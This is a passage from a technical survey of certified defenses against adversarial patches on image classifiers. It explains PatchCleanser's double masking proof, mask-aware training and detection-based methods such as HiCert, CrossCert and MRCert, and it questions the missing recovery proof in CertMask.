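"Cat" is the majority label, so PatchCleanser tests the masks that gave "fox" and "dog". With the "fox" mask in place, the second mask at row 33 and column 99 hides the rest of the patch, and the label changes to "dog". The labels are not unanimous, so PatchCleanser rejects "fox". The "dog" mask already hides the whole patch, so all 36 second-round copies are labeled "dog". PatchCleanser returns "dog", although only one of the 36 first-round copies had that label.

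A weaker patch might change the prediction to "cat" on only ten of the masked copies, leaving "dog" as the majority. Each of the ten "cat" masks then fails its test, because one of the second masks hides the patch and changes the prediction back to "dog". PatchCleanser therefore returns the majority label, which is again "dog".

### Why two-mask correctness is enough

These examples depend on the classifier recognizing the dog whenever the patch is hidden. The precise condition, called two-mask correctness, is that the base classifier gives the true label y to the clean image under every pair of masks in the set, including pairs that use the same mask twice. If this condition holds and the set covers every allowed patch, PatchCleanser returns y whatever the attacker does.

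For the proof, let M* be a mask that hides the attacker's whole patch. The attacked image and the clean image differ only inside the patch, so they become identical once M* is in place. They stay identical when the defender adds any second mask M. Two-mask correctness therefore gives

label of the attacked image under M* and M = label of the clean image under M* and M = y

for every M in the set. The case M = M* shows that M* alone also gives y. None of the three exits can then return a wrong label:

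- **Unanimous first round.** One of the 36 labels comes from M* and is y. If all the labels agree, they are all y.
- **Confirmed dissenting label.** Whichever mask dissented, M* is among the second masks, and the copy with both masks gets the label y. If all the two-mask labels agree, they are therefore y.
- **Majority by default.** Suppose the majority label were wrong. M* gives y, so it would be one of the dissenting masks. All of its two-mask labels are y, so PatchCleanser would already have returned y in the second round. The majority label must therefore be y.

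Xiang and colleagues also attacked 1,000 ImageNet images with patches optimized against the undefended transformer, trying ten random locations with 200 optimization steps. The undefended network got every image wrong, while PatchCleanser got 69.9% right. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on the same images was 63.6%, so its accuracy under the strongest possible attack is at most 6.3 points higher than that.

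### Why certification takes more passes than inference

The attacker could put the patch anywhere, so any of the 36 masks could be M*, and any mask could be paired with it in the second round. Certification therefore has to check every pair. The order of the two masks does not matter, so there are 630 pairs of different masks and 36 single masks, for a total of 666 masked copies to classify. The image is certified only if the classifier labels all of them correctly.

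Ordinary use takes much less computation. An image with two-mask correctness also gets the right label under every single mask, so without a patch, PatchCleanser always stops after the first round of 36 passes. Clean images that fail the certificate may need the second round, where each dissenting mask adds at most 35 new copies. An attacker can cause more disagreement and therefore more computation, but never more than 666 passes in total.

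PatchCleanser's small loss of clean accuracy also comes from these clean images without a certificate. If one mask hides a dog's head and the classifier labels the rest "cat" wherever the second mask is placed, PatchCleanser returns "cat", even though the other 35 first masks gave the correct label. This seems to be rare on ImageNet, where the transformer has 84.8% clean accuracy without the defense and 83.9% with it.

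Xiang and colleagues also describe challenger masking, a second round that needs less computation. It takes two masks that gave different labels, a candidate and a challenger, applies both to the image, and classifies the result. If this gives the challenger's label, the method drops the candidate; otherwise it drops the challenger. It repeats this until only one label remains. Under two-mask correctness, any pair that includes M* gives y, so M* is never dropped, and the certified accuracy is the same as with double masking.

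Each comparison removes one mask, so challenger masking needs at most 36 + 35 = 71 passes. Its clean accuracy is slightly lower because a misleading mask can win after a few comparisons, whereas double masking tests it against all 36 second masks, so Xiang and colleagues chose double masking as the main method. CertMask, by Lyu and colleagues, drops the second round.

### How many masks to use

With fewer masks, each one must be wider for the set to cover every possible patch position. The table applies the formulas to a 32×32 patch on a 224×224 image. The fourth column gives the largest share of the image that two masks can hide together.

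| Number of masks | Mask width | Hidden by one mask | Hidden by two masks, at most | Copies to check for a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 128 | 33% | 63% | 10 |
| 9 | 96 | 18% | 37% | 45 |
| 16 | 80 | 13% | 26% | 136 |
| 25 | 70 | 10% | 20% | 325 |
| 36 | 64 | 8% | 16% | 666 |

Xiang and colleagues tested different mask sets on 5,000 ImageNet images. PatchCleanser certified 44.3% of the images with four masks and 62.2% with 36. Clean accuracy rose much less, from 82.7% to 83.8%. The four-mask result is perhaps surprisingly high, since a single pair of those masks can hide almost two thirds of the photograph. Even the four-mask version certified far more images than PatchGuard.

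Certified accuracy rises quickly with the first additional masks and then levels off. The formulas suggest this is because a mask can never be narrower than the patch, so adding masks narrows them less and less. Going from 4 masks to 36 halves their width to 64 pixels, but going from 36 to 144 narrows them only to 48 pixels and raises the number of copies to check from 666 to 10,440. PATCHCURE, by Xiang and colleagues, offers another way to trade accuracy for speed and includes PatchCleanser as a special case.

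PatchCleanser certifies images with large objects more often, since a mask or the patch can completely hide a small object. It certified every test image of hamsters and African hunting dogs, but only 4% of the images in the classes "Appenzeller" (a Swiss dog breed) and "screen". Object size explains only part of this difference between classes. ImageNet also has a separate class for monitors, for example, so a small loss of detail may be enough to change "screen" to "monitor".

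### Training the classifier to tolerate masks

PatchCleanser works with an ordinary pretrained network, but it certifies more images if the network has learned to recognize partly hidden objects. Xiang and colleagues train the network with Cutout, an existing method that hides random parts of the training images, using two 128×128 masks on each 224×224 image. As with interval bounds, the certificates are valid however the network is trained.

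The table shows certified accuracy with and without this training. The patches cover 2% of the pixels on ImageNet and 2.4% on the other two datasets. SVHN contains small photographs of house numbers, with one digit at the centre of each. ResMLP is a network that uses neither convolution nor attention.

| Base classifier | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, random masks | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, random masks | SVHN, ordinary | SVHN, random masks |
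|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 41.6% | 53.0% | 39.4% | 78.8% | 0.9% | 65.3% |
| ViT | 59.4% | 62.1% | 77.5% | 89.1% | 18.4% | 71.7% |
| ResMLP | 53.1% | 53.8% | 62.0% | 78.0% | 8.8% | 57.0% |

The gains on ImageNet are small for the transformer and ResMLP, partly because ImageNet is hard to train on, according to Xiang and colleagues. The transformer does best in every column, probably because transformers already tolerate missing pixels better.

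A model can have high clean accuracy and still certify very few images. With ordinary training, the defended ResNet classified 96.6% of clean SVHN images correctly but certified less than 1% of them. A digit takes up only a small area, and hiding one stroke can make an 8 look like a 3, so at least one of the 666 masked copies almost always gets a wrong label.

#### Searching for the most harmful masks

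Many random masks hide only background or unimportant parts of the object, so the network learns little from them. In *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023) instead look for the pair of masks that gives the highest classification loss on each training image, and train on that pair. This suits the certificate, which depends on the worst pair rather than the average one.

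Checking every pair would take 45 passes per training image with 9 masks and 666 with 36, far too many to repeat throughout training. Greedy Cutout instead searches in two steps. It first tries each mask alone and keeps the one with the highest loss. It then combines that mask with each of the others and keeps the pair with the highest loss. This takes 9 + 8 = 17 passes with 9 masks and 36 + 35 = 71 with 36.

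The search can miss the worst pair of masks. If a bird is recognizable from either its head or its tail, hiding only one of them does little harm, so the first step may choose a mask somewhere else, and the search then never tries hiding both. But training does not require the exact worst pair, since a nearly worst one still teaches the network to rely on other evidence.

Saha and colleagues report that certified accuracy against patches covering 3% of an ImageNet image rose from 58.1% with random masks to 62.3% with Greedy Cutout, on the same type of vision transformer. For 2% patches, Xiang's *patch defense leaderboard* lists 64.9% certified and 82.4% clean accuracy for a version of PatchCleanser with masks of several sizes. Its certified accuracy is 2.8 points higher than the original PatchCleanser's, and its clean accuracy is 1.5 points lower.

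The 2% comparison may understate the benefit of the search, because the two defenses started from different networks. The network Saha and colleagues used had 83.0% accuracy without a defense, compared with 84.8% for the original. The leaderboard has a second entry for the same method, with 63.1% certified accuracy. It lists the 64.9% as the result for a known patch size of 2%, so some of the difference may come from adjusting the training to that size.

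#### Traffic signs

Mask training matters most when a small detail determines the class. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested PatchCleanser on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. They used 36 masks and patches covering 2.4% of the image. With ordinary training, a ResNet-50 had 96.1% clean accuracy under the defense but only 4.8% certified accuracy, and a small five-layer network had 1.7% certified accuracy.

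The cause was the four central masks, which hid the middle of the sign. With one of these masks applied, the small network misclassified 50% to 59% of the signs, compared with about 3% when a single mask covered part of the border. None of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test got a certificate, because signs for 30, 50 and 80 look alike without their digits.

Saxena and colleagues then trained the networks on signs hidden by pairs of the defense's own masks. Half of the time, they drew one mask from the central 4×4 block of the mask grid; otherwise, they drew both from the whole grid. This method does not require a search for the worst pair. Certified accuracy rose to 60.0% for the ResNet-50 and 53.5% for the small network, while clean accuracy under the defense fell by 2.4 and 0.6 points. The networks presumably learned to recognize a sign from the parts of its digits or symbol left visible.

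The comparison does not show how much these masks contributed, because the baseline networks had no mask training. Training with PatchCleanser's usual random masks might have produced much of the same gain, as it did on SVHN. Saxena and colleagues also trained each network only once and tested it on 2,000 of the 12,630 test images.

They also attacked the signs with real patches, optimized against the undefended network. Without mask training, PatchCleanser lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy under attack from 76.6% to 74.6%, because the network made so many errors on masked signs. With mask training, PatchCleanser raised it from 80.7% to 85.7%. Adding PatchCleanser to an existing sign classifier without retraining it could therefore lower its accuracy against a simple attack.

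### Images with several labels

Some classifiers give an image several labels, such as "dog", "bicycle" and "person" for a street scene. *PatchDEMUX* extends certified defenses to these classifiers by treating each label as a separate yes-or-no question and defending each answer. With PatchCleanser as the underlying defense, one pass over a masked copy answers the questions for all labels at once, so each label does not need its own set of passes.

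A label that is present counts as a guaranteed detection if it has a certificate and as missed if it doesn't. An absent label without a certificate counts as a false alarm. Certified recall is the share of present labels that the system is guaranteed to find. Certified precision is the number of guaranteed detections divided by the sum of guaranteed detections and possible false alarms.

These counts are too pessimistic if the attacker has only one patch. Suppose a patch in the bottom left corner could hide the dog and the bicycle, while only a patch near the top could hide the people. Each of the three labels can be hidden by a patch at some location, so the simple count gives a certified recall of zero. But a single patch cannot be in both places, so the classifier always detects at least one of the three labels, and the recall is at least 1/3.

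PatchDEMUX can take the patch's location into account because PatchCleanser's proof uses only the pairs that include M*. If a label passes the check for every pair that includes a given mask, that label is safe from any patch the mask hides, even if other pairs fail. The defender records which masks fail for each label, then finds the mask that leaves the most labels vulnerable at once.

The main results are for 2% patches on MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with 80 object classes. Scores are average precision, which summarizes precision across different levels of recall. On clean images, a vision transformer scored 91.1% without a defense and 85.3% with PatchDEMUX. The certified score was 41.8% with the simple count and 44.9% when the defender took the patch's location into account. On PASCAL VOC, which has 20 classes, the defended model scored 92.6% on clean images and had a certified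 score of 56.0%.

The large gap between clean and certified scores on MS-COCO probably comes from its many small objects, which a single mask can hide completely. Using 16 masks instead of 36 reduced the number of masked copies to check per image from 666 to 136 and lowered the scores by at most two points.

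## Certifying the prediction or only detecting the attack

PatchCleanser needs a second round of masks because it always has to return the correct label. A defense that can raise an alert instead of returning a label can stop after the first round and certify more images. Minority Reports, PatchGuard++, PatchCensor and HiCert all make this trade, and ViP has one version for recovery and one for detection. CrossCert and MRCert add guarantees that neither plain recovery nor plain detection provides.

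| Guarantee for a certified image, under any allowed patch | Defenses |
|---|---|
| Correct label | Interval bounds, derandomized smoothing, MajorCert, Clipped BagNet, BagCert, PatchGuard, PatchCleanser, PATCHCURE, ViP (recovery) |
| Correct label among the top k | CostCert |
| Correct label or an alert | Minority Reports, PatchGuard++, PatchCensor, ViP (detection), HiCert, CrossCert |
| Correct label and no alert | CrossCert, for a smaller set of images |
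| Correct label, and for some images also a certificate on the patched image itself | MRCert |

CertMask is missing from the table because its paper reports recovery but does not prove it.

### What one round of masks can prove

The simplest detector labels the unmasked image and one masked copy for each mask in a covering set. It raises an alert if any copy's label differs from the unmasked image's label. A clean image is certified if every masked copy receives the true label y. Zhou and colleagues call this rule one-masking agreement.

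Suppose a patch changes the label of the unmasked image from y to z. The copy whose mask hides the whole patch still gets the label y, as in PatchCleanser's proof. Since y differs from z, the detector raises an alert.

With PatchCleanser's default masks, this check involves 36 copies, all among the 666 that the classifier must get right for PatchCleanser to certify the image. So if both defenses use the same classifier and masks, every image that PatchCleanser certifies also passes the detection check.

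One round is not enough for recovery, because images with different true labels can produce the same votes. Suppose there are four masks, and the classifier correctly labels clean photographs of a dog and a fox under each of them. An attacker puts a patch on the dog photograph where only the first mask hides it. The classifier still labels the first masked copy "dog", but the attacker makes it label the other three "fox". On the fox photograph, the attacker gets the same votes by putting a patch where only the second mask hides it and changing only the first copy's label to "dog".

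Both attacks produce the votes dog, fox, fox, fox. No rule based only on these votes can return the right label for both photographs, but a detector can raise an alert in both cases. A majority vote would work if more than half of the copies were guaranteed to hide the patch, but when the mask is small, most copies still show all or part of the patch.

### When an alert is enough

A detector reports an attack without undoing it, so an attacker who cannot cause a silent error can still cause an alert. In a certified scene, any patch that changes the label of the unmasked image triggers an alert. Such patches are easy to make, as the undefended transformer in PatchCleanser's attack test misclassified all 1,000 attacked images. A sticker left in view could trigger alerts indefinitely. Xiang and colleagues note that this can disable a system with no human to take over, such as a fully driverless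 car.

An alert is more useful when a person or a slower system can handle the doubtful cases. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a checkpoint that uses face recognition. If a sticker on someone's face triggers an alert, staff can inspect that person, so the sticker does not help the wearer pass as somebody else. Someone who only wants to hold up the queue could still do so by triggering alerts.

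The absence of an alert does not prove that an image is safe. The guarantee covers patched versions of certified images, and it is unknown whether the clean original would have been certified. Zhou and colleagues show a German 50 km/h sign that the classifier labels correctly, although it labels some of the masked copies as 100 km/h. A patch placed under one of those masks can change the label of all the other copies to 100 km/h as well. The labels then agree, so the detector raises no alert even though the speed limit is wrong.

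### From Minority Reports to ViP

Michael McCoyd and colleagues introduced masking for certified detection in 2020 with Minority Reports, which slides a mask over the image and compares the predictions. It was slow on large images. *CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of almost a month for ImageNet.

PatchGuard++, which Xiang and Mittal published in 2021, masks the feature grid instead of the image. It ignores a disagreeing copy unless the classifier's confidence in that copy's label is above a threshold τ. This avoids many false alerts but makes certificates harder to get. The copy that hides the patch counts only if the classifier's confidence in its label is above τ, and the defender does not know which copy that will be. A certificate therefore requires the classifier to give every masked copy of the clean image the true label with confidence above τ. On ImageNet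 with patches covering 2% of the pixels, PatchGuard++ certified 39.0% of images with τ = 0.5 and 28.0% with τ = 0.8.

PatchCensor (Huang, Ma and Li, 2023) and the detection side of ViP (Li, Zhang and Xie, 2022) use plain one-masking agreement with vision transformers. PatchCensor certified 69.4% of ImageNet images against 2% patches, and ViP certified 74.6%. ViP's transformer is a masked autoencoder, which first learns to reconstruct images from a small visible part. Zhou and colleagues suspect this training explains much of ViP's lead, since the two detectors use the same certification rule, but they did not test this separately.

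PatchCensor and ViP guarantee an alert whenever a patch changes the label that the clean image would have received. Their check compares the masked copies with the classifier's own label, so it doesn't need the true label. For correctly classified images, this is the same guarantee as before. But if the classifier already misclassifies the clean image, an attacker can keep the wrong label and use the patch to remove any disagreement that would have caused an alert.

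One-masking agreement can do little for misclassified images. It can guarantee an alert for every wrong label only if the model gives all of an image's masked copies the true label. Zhou and colleagues found only one such image among 8,751 misclassified ImageNet photographs.

### Counting false alerts

Clean accuracy means different things in different detection papers. PatchCensor and ViP count an image as correct if the classifier labels it correctly, even if the detector raises an alert. Minority Reports and PatchGuard++ count such an alert as a failure.

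With one-masking agreement, a correctly classified clean image passes without an alert only if the model also assigns the true label to all its masked copies. The condition for certification is the same, so ViP's 74.6% certified accuracy is also the share of clean images it labels correctly without an alert. Its stated clean accuracy is 83.7%, so about 11% of the images it classifies correctly cause false alerts.

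Xiang and colleagues compared Minority Reports with PatchCleanser on ImageNet, using vision transformers, the same masks and 2% patches. Minority Reports certified up to 74.3% of images for detection, while PatchCleanser certified about 62% for recovery. Minority Reports can trade certified accuracy for clean accuracy, and when its clean accuracy was near 84%, about the same as PatchCleanser's, it certified only about 60% of images. Clean accuracy here presumably counts false alerts as errors, since otherwise changing how readily the detector alerts would not affect it.

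Minority Reports gave a weaker guarantee than PatchCleanser, yet at equal clean accuracy it certified no more images. Detection certified more only when the user accepted more false alerts.

### HiCert: certifying images whose copies disagree

One misleading mask is enough to deny an image a certificate under one-masking agreement. Zhou and colleagues relaxed this condition in HiCert, which they published in December 2025. They noticed that when a mask causes a wrong label, the classifier often has low confidence in it. HiCert therefore certifies a clean image if every masked copy with a wrong label has confidence below τ. In use, it raises an alert if either of these is true:

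- a masked copy has a different label from the unmasked image;
- a masked copy has the same label as the unmasked image, but with confidence below τ.

Suppose an attacker patches a certified image and the classifier wrongly labels it z. The copy whose mask hides the patch gets the same label and confidence as it did on the clean image. If that label is not z, the disagreement causes an alert. If it is z, the copy was already mislabeled on the clean image, so its confidence is below τ, which also causes an alert.

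In the 50 km/h sign example, HiCert could thus certify the image if the classifier had low confidence in its label for each masked copy it read as 100. The attacker can still make all the labels agree, but cannot raise the classifier's confidence on the copy whose mask hides the patch.

The low threshold for a certificate leads to more false alerts. The table shows ImageNet results for 32×32 patches, with the same masked autoencoder and masks for every detector. The third column is derived from the paper's breakdown of the test images, and the last gives false alerts as a share of correctly classified clean images.

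| Detector | Certified | Clean image correct and no alert | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard++ rule, τ = 0.8 | 42.4% | 82.0% | 0.7% |
| PatchGuard++ rule, τ = 0.5 | 61.4% | 77.9% | 5.6% |
| One-masking agreement | 69.3% | 69.3% | 16.0% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.5 | 77.9% | 61.4% | 25.6% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 82.0% | 42.4% | 48.6% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.9 | 82.4% | 13.7% | 83.4% |

At the same threshold, PatchGuard++'s certified accuracy equals the percentage of images that HiCert classifies correctly without an alert, and HiCert's certified accuracy equals that percentage for PatchGuard++. PatchGuard++ certifies an image when all its copies are confidently right, and HiCert raises no alert on a correctly classified image under the same condition. HiCert certifies a correctly classified image when no copy is confidently wrong, which is also when PatchGuard++ raises no alert on it. HiCert therefore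 gets its higher certified accuracy entirely by accepting more false alerts.

This is also why certified detection means little without the false alert rate. With τ = 1, HiCert would raise an alert on practically every image and could certify them all. With τ = 0.8, its certified accuracy is only half a percentage point below the classifier's clean accuracy of 82.5%, but nearly half of the certified images cause an alert even without an attack.

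The extra alerts are still useful when a silent error would be dangerous. With τ = 0.8, HiCert failed to raise an alert on 6.1% of misclassified clean images, compared with 37.9% for one-masking agreement. Among images that caused no alert, 97.5% had the correct label, against 91.3% with one-masking agreement. On German traffic signs, HiCert certified 91.7% of images, and one-masking agreement certified 74.3%.

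Zhou and colleagues then attacked the detectors with real patches between 32 and 96 pixels wide. On ImageNet, the attack evaded one-masking agreement on more than a quarter of the images at every patch size, and HiCert on less than a fifth. With 32-pixel patches, it succeeded on almost every ImageNet image that one-masking agreement had not certified, so the certificate left out few images that the detector could protect. On traffic signs, however, the same attack failed on many uncertified images.

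### CrossCert: a correct label without an alert

Adding a one-round detector to PatchCleanser would not help users decide whether to trust its label. PatchCleanser needs its second round only when the first-round labels disagree, and that disagreement would also trigger the detector. Users would therefore see an alert even when PatchCleanser had recovered the correct label.

CrossCert instead runs two recovery defenses, PatchCleanser and a vote among ablated copies. It returns PatchCleanser's label and raises an alert if the vote gives a different one. If both defenses certify a clean image and agree on its label, no patch can change either label, so no patch can cause an alert. Zhou and colleagues call this guarantee unwavering certification.

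Detecting an attack requires only one of the two defenses to certify the image, provided both label the clean version correctly. The certified defense keeps the correct label under attack, so a patch that makes PatchCleanser return a wrong label must cause a disagreement with the vote.

The full version can also certify some images that neither defense certifies alone. For each patch location, it computes which wrong labels an attacker might get from each defense. Suppose the only wrong label that a patch in one corner could produce is "fox" from PatchCleanser and "wolf" from the vote. The attacker cannot get the same wrong label from both defenses, so the attack causes an alert. The image gets a detection certificate if, at every location, the two defenses have no possible wrong label in common.

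PatchCleanser normally tests only the first-round masks whose predictions differ from the majority label. This version of CrossCert tests every first-round mask, so on a certified image it always reaches the mask that hides the patch and confirms the correct label. If no mask passes the test, CrossCert returns the majority label with an alert.

With a vision transformer, CrossCert obtained these results on the standard patch sizes:

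| Dataset and patch size | Clean accuracy | Certified detection | Certified recovery | Correct and never an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1% | 81.7% | 67.8% | 61.9% | 44.7% |
| ImageNet, 2% | 81.8% | 63.2% | 57.8% | 39.5% |
| ImageNet, 3% | 81.6% | 59.5% | 54.6% | 35.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 2.4% | 98.7% | 91.6% | 88.7% | 67.7% |

The location-by-location analysis added about two points of certified detection for 2% patches on ImageNet, but the result was still well below the 74.0% that Zhou and colleagues measured for ViP. The last column is much lower than the recovery column because the vote must certify the image too, and voting is the weaker of the two defenses on ImageNet.

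The CrossCert paper gives no false alert rate, but the rate is probably more than 10%. In the later MRCert experiments, the voting defense had 71.4% clean accuracy, about ten points lower than PatchCleanser in CrossCert. If the voting defense was about as accurate in the original experiments, then on at least a tenth of ImageNet images it was wrong and PatchCleanser was right, and each of these images causes a false alert.

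### MRCert: certifying an image that may already be patched

CrossCert's certificates still apply only to clean test images. MRCert, from October 2026, can also certify the label it returns for an image that already contains a patch. Unlike an alert, a certificate means the user can trust the label.

Double masking cannot provide this by itself. When there is no true label to check against, the natural test is whether every two-mask copy gets the same label as the unmasked image. Suppose a patch changes the label of a certified image from "dog" to "cat". The copy whose mask hides the patch still gets "dog", so the test fails. Zhou and colleagues use this argument to prove that the test never certifies a patched version of a certified image if the patch changes the label of the unmasked image.

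MRCert uses more masks and treats apparently clean and apparently patched images differently. It chooses a label as follows:

1. If all two-mask copies have the same label as the unmasked image, return that label.
2. Otherwise, look for one mask whose label stays the same when any two further masks are added, and return that label.
3. Otherwise, look for a pair of masks whose shared label stays the same when any two further masks are added, and return that label.
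4. Otherwise, return the label of the unmasked image.

A label from step 1 gets a certificate if the classifier also gives that label to every three-mask copy. A label from step 2 gets one if, for at least one mask, the classifier still gives that label when any three further masks are added. Labels from steps 3 and 4 never get a certificate.

For example, suppose the received image contains a patch, and the classifier labels it "dog" under mask M₁ and any three more masks. Suppose a second image differs from the received one by a single patch, and mask M₂ hides the difference. The classifier then also labels the second image "dog" under M₁, M₂ and any two more masks. On the second image, each of the first three steps would have to check a copy that includes both M₁ and M₂, so none of them could return another label. The third step would succeed if the first two had not.

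Like the voting certificates, this certificate covers the clean original, so MRCert would also label the original "dog", although that label may be wrong. The certificate assumes that the attacker has added at most one patch.

If a clean image keeps its correct label under every combination of four masks, every patched version of it is guaranteed a certificate. Double masking would need the same condition against two patches. On ImageNet, 38.7% of clean images met this condition for 16×16 patches but only 15.6% for 32×32 patches. The figures for the voting defense were 30.5% and 12.1%, and its clean accuracy was about ten points below MRCert's 81.3%.

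Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 random images from each dataset. The table covers only the attacked images that the undefended network misclassified, and shows how many of them MRCert both labeled correctly and certified. PATCHCURE, which uses double masking, certified none of them.

| Dataset | 16×16 patch | 32×32 patch |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 35.1% | 24.8% |
| ImageNette | 88.1% | 80.2% |
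| CIFAR-10 | 41.5% | 46.6% |

PATCHCURE was more accurate than MRCert under this attack. With 32×32 patches on ImageNet, it labeled 62.2% of the 500 attacked images correctly, compared with 49.0% for MRCert. It also certified more clean images under the ordinary definition of recovery, 53.4% compared with 39.5%. A user who only wants the correct label as often as possible would do better with PATCHCURE.

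MRCert does not raise alerts, so it has no false alert rate. A cautious system might treat a missing certificate as an alert, but it would then reject about 29% of the clean ImageNet images that MRCert labels correctly with the 16-pixel setting, and about 51% with the 32-pixel setting. An attacker could also use a patch to remove the certificates from most other images.

### CertMask's missing proof

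CertMask, which Lyu and colleagues presented at AAAI 2026, would be a much simpler way to recover labels. It uses one round of masks, yet its reported accuracy on ImageNet with 2% patches is 75.5% certified and 84.5% clean. Its certified accuracy is 13.4 points higher than PatchCleanser's.

CertMask arranges its masks so that k of them hide any possible patch, then combines the labels as follows:

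1. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. If they disagree and one label appears exactly k times, return that label.
3. Otherwise, return the most common label.

The second step makes sense if the patch changes the label of every copy in which it remains visible, because the true label then appears exactly k times, once for each copy that hides the patch. But an attacker does not have to change the labels of all the other copies.

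Suppose k = 1, there are four masks, and the classifier gives the true label y to every masked copy of the clean image. The attacker adds a patch that one mask hides, and the patch changes the label of just one of the other three copies to z. The votes are now y, y, y, z, and CertMask's second step returns the wrong label z because it appears exactly once. Correct labels under every single mask on the clean image are therefore not enough for recovery with this rule. Correct labels under every pair of masks would not help either, because CertMask never evaluates pairs.

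The main experiments use k = 6, with 48-pixel masks for 2% patches. The paper's formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks for this setting. If a patch changes the label to z on exactly six of the copies in which it is visible, the rule returns z even though the other 1,170 copies have the true label. An attacker might find it hard to change exactly six, but a certificate has to rule out that possibility. Changing how the votes are counted would not solve the problem, since the dog and fox example also works for larger k, as long as fewer than half of the masks hide the patch.

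Lyu and colleagues prove four theorems about when a mask covers a patch and how many masks are needed. None shows that the vote returns the right label. The paper defines certified accuracy as the share of images that pass its certification procedure, but it does not state the procedure or link to code for it.

The reported figures suggest that the procedure counts images whose masked copies all have the correct label. For 3% patches, using each mask once gave 82.0% clean and 78.6% certified accuracy, and repeating the same masks six times gave exactly the same results. Repetition cannot change whether all the labels are correct. Putting the additional masks in new positions instead lowered certified accuracy to 74.0%, as expected if more copies had to be correct. This pattern does not prove which check the authors used.

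The paper also reports about 66.8% certified accuracy for patches up to 130 pixels wide, which is hard to reconcile with its other results. In a test against smaller patches, certified accuracy was only about 62% with 120-pixel masks. A 130-pixel patch would require even larger masks, which should lower certified accuracy further.

If the procedure does count unanimous correct labels, CertMask's figures would be valid for detection, provided the system raised an alert whenever the masked copies disagreed. The 75.5% would then be comparable to the detection results of ViP (74.6%) and Minority Reports (74.3%), and CertMask's apparent lead over PatchCleanser would come from comparing two different guarantees.

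## Network requirements and running cost

The defenses also differ in which networks they work with and how much computation they need to label an image. The proofs depend on some of the network requirements. The others affect only accuracy, so a defender who ignores them still gets valid certificates, but for few images.

| Defense | The proof needs | Good accuracy also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | Layers whose output ranges the defender can compute | A small network trained on its own bounds |
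| Derandomized smoothing | Any classifier that gives the same answer to the same input | Training on ablated images |
| Clipped BagNet, BagCert, PatchGuard | Small receptive fields and a rule that limits the effect of corrupted scores | Training aimed at the certificate |
| PatchCleanser | Any classifier that gives the same answer to the same input | Tolerance of masks, usually from training |

Interval bounds for a network as deep as ResNet-50, for example, would be valid but almost certainly too wide to certify anything.

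Only the BagNet methods have a proof that excludes most existing networks, and their small receptive fields reduce both accuracy and speed. In the PATCHCURE experiments, Xiang and colleagues trained undefended networks with a recent recipe. On ImageNet, the BagNet with a 17-pixel receptive field reached 67.3% accuracy and ResNet-50 reached 80.1%. The gap had been about 20 points in their PatchGuard experiments, so better training had closed roughly a third of it. BagNet was also slower, at 192 images per second compared with 296 for ResNet-50, because it shrinks the image less from layer to layer and so has more features to compute.

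Derandomized smoothing and PatchCleanser can both start from a pretrained network. For smoothing, *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* fine-tunes public ImageNet networks on ablated images for 30 epochs. On one GPU, this took a few hours for the small networks and about two days for the largest. The networks need no special input layer. Levine and Feizi had used six colour channels to distinguish erased pixels from black ones, but the later paper reproduced their results by setting erased pixels to zero.

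PatchCleanser can use a pretrained network with no changes at all, although mask training greatly increases its certified accuracy on some datasets.

### Why transformers suit ablation

A convolutional network processes every pixel of an ablated image, including the erased ones, but a transformer can skip most of the erased pixels. With tokens of 16×16 pixels, a 224×224 image becomes a 14×14 grid of 196 tokens. A visible column 19 pixels wide usually overlaps two columns of this grid and occasionally three, so only 28 or 42 tokens contain visible pixels.

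Smoothed ViT, the defense in the 2022 conference version of the paper, adds position information to all the tokens, then drops those that are completely erased, so the attention layers process only the rest. Dropping the erased tokens removes no information because each remaining token still carries its position, and accuracy on ablated images barely changes.

For N tokens with d numbers each, the cost of a transformer layer is roughly proportional to

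N²d + Nd².

The N²d term comes from attention and the Nd² term from the fully connected layers. Since d is normally larger than N, the Nd² term dominates, and computation is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. Keeping 28 of 196 tokens should therefore reduce the computation per pass by a factor of about seven. In measurements, the 224 passes of the defended ViT-B, a transformer with 86 million parameters, took 33 times as long as one ordinary pass, so each pass was about 6.8 times faster.

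Transformers are also better at classifying the columns. Attention connects all the visible tokens from the first layer on, while a convolutional network combines distant parts of the column only gradually. On ImageNet columns, the transformer ViT-S was up to 12 points more accurate than ResNet-50, which has slightly more parameters.

*Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* reports these ImageNet results for 19-pixel columns and patches covering 2% of the image. The times are for 1,024 images.

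| Base classifier | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Time without defense | Time with defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 51.5% | 18.3% | 0.67 s | 149.5 s |
| ViT-S | 63.5% | 31.6% | 0.4 s | 14.0 s |
| Wide ResNet-101-2 | 61.4% | 28.1% | 3.1 s | 694.5 s |
| ViT-B | 69.3% | 38.3% | 0.95 s | 31.5 s |
| ViT-B, every tenth column | 68.3% | 36.9% | 0.95 s | 3.2 s |

Replacing ResNet-50 with ViT-S raised certified accuracy by 13 points. Replacing a Wide ResNet with the larger ViT-B raised it by 10 points, even though the Wide ResNet has more parameters than ViT-B. On CIFAR-10, the transformers' certified accuracy against 4×4 patches was about 5 points higher than that of similar ResNets.

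The advantage of transformers is somewhat smaller than 13 points, because 19-pixel columns are a poor choice for ResNet-50. Training and certifying it with 37-pixel columns instead raised its certified accuracy from 18% to 27%, only 6 points below the transformer's.

Dropping tokens also made it practical to try block ablation on ImageNet, where a full vote needs 224 × 224 = 50,176 blocks. With 75-pixel blocks placed ten pixels apart, the defended ViT-S took only 2.8 times as long as an undefended ResNet-50. However, certified accuracy was lower with blocks than with columns, by up to 5 percentage points for ViT-B.

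### ECViT and ViP

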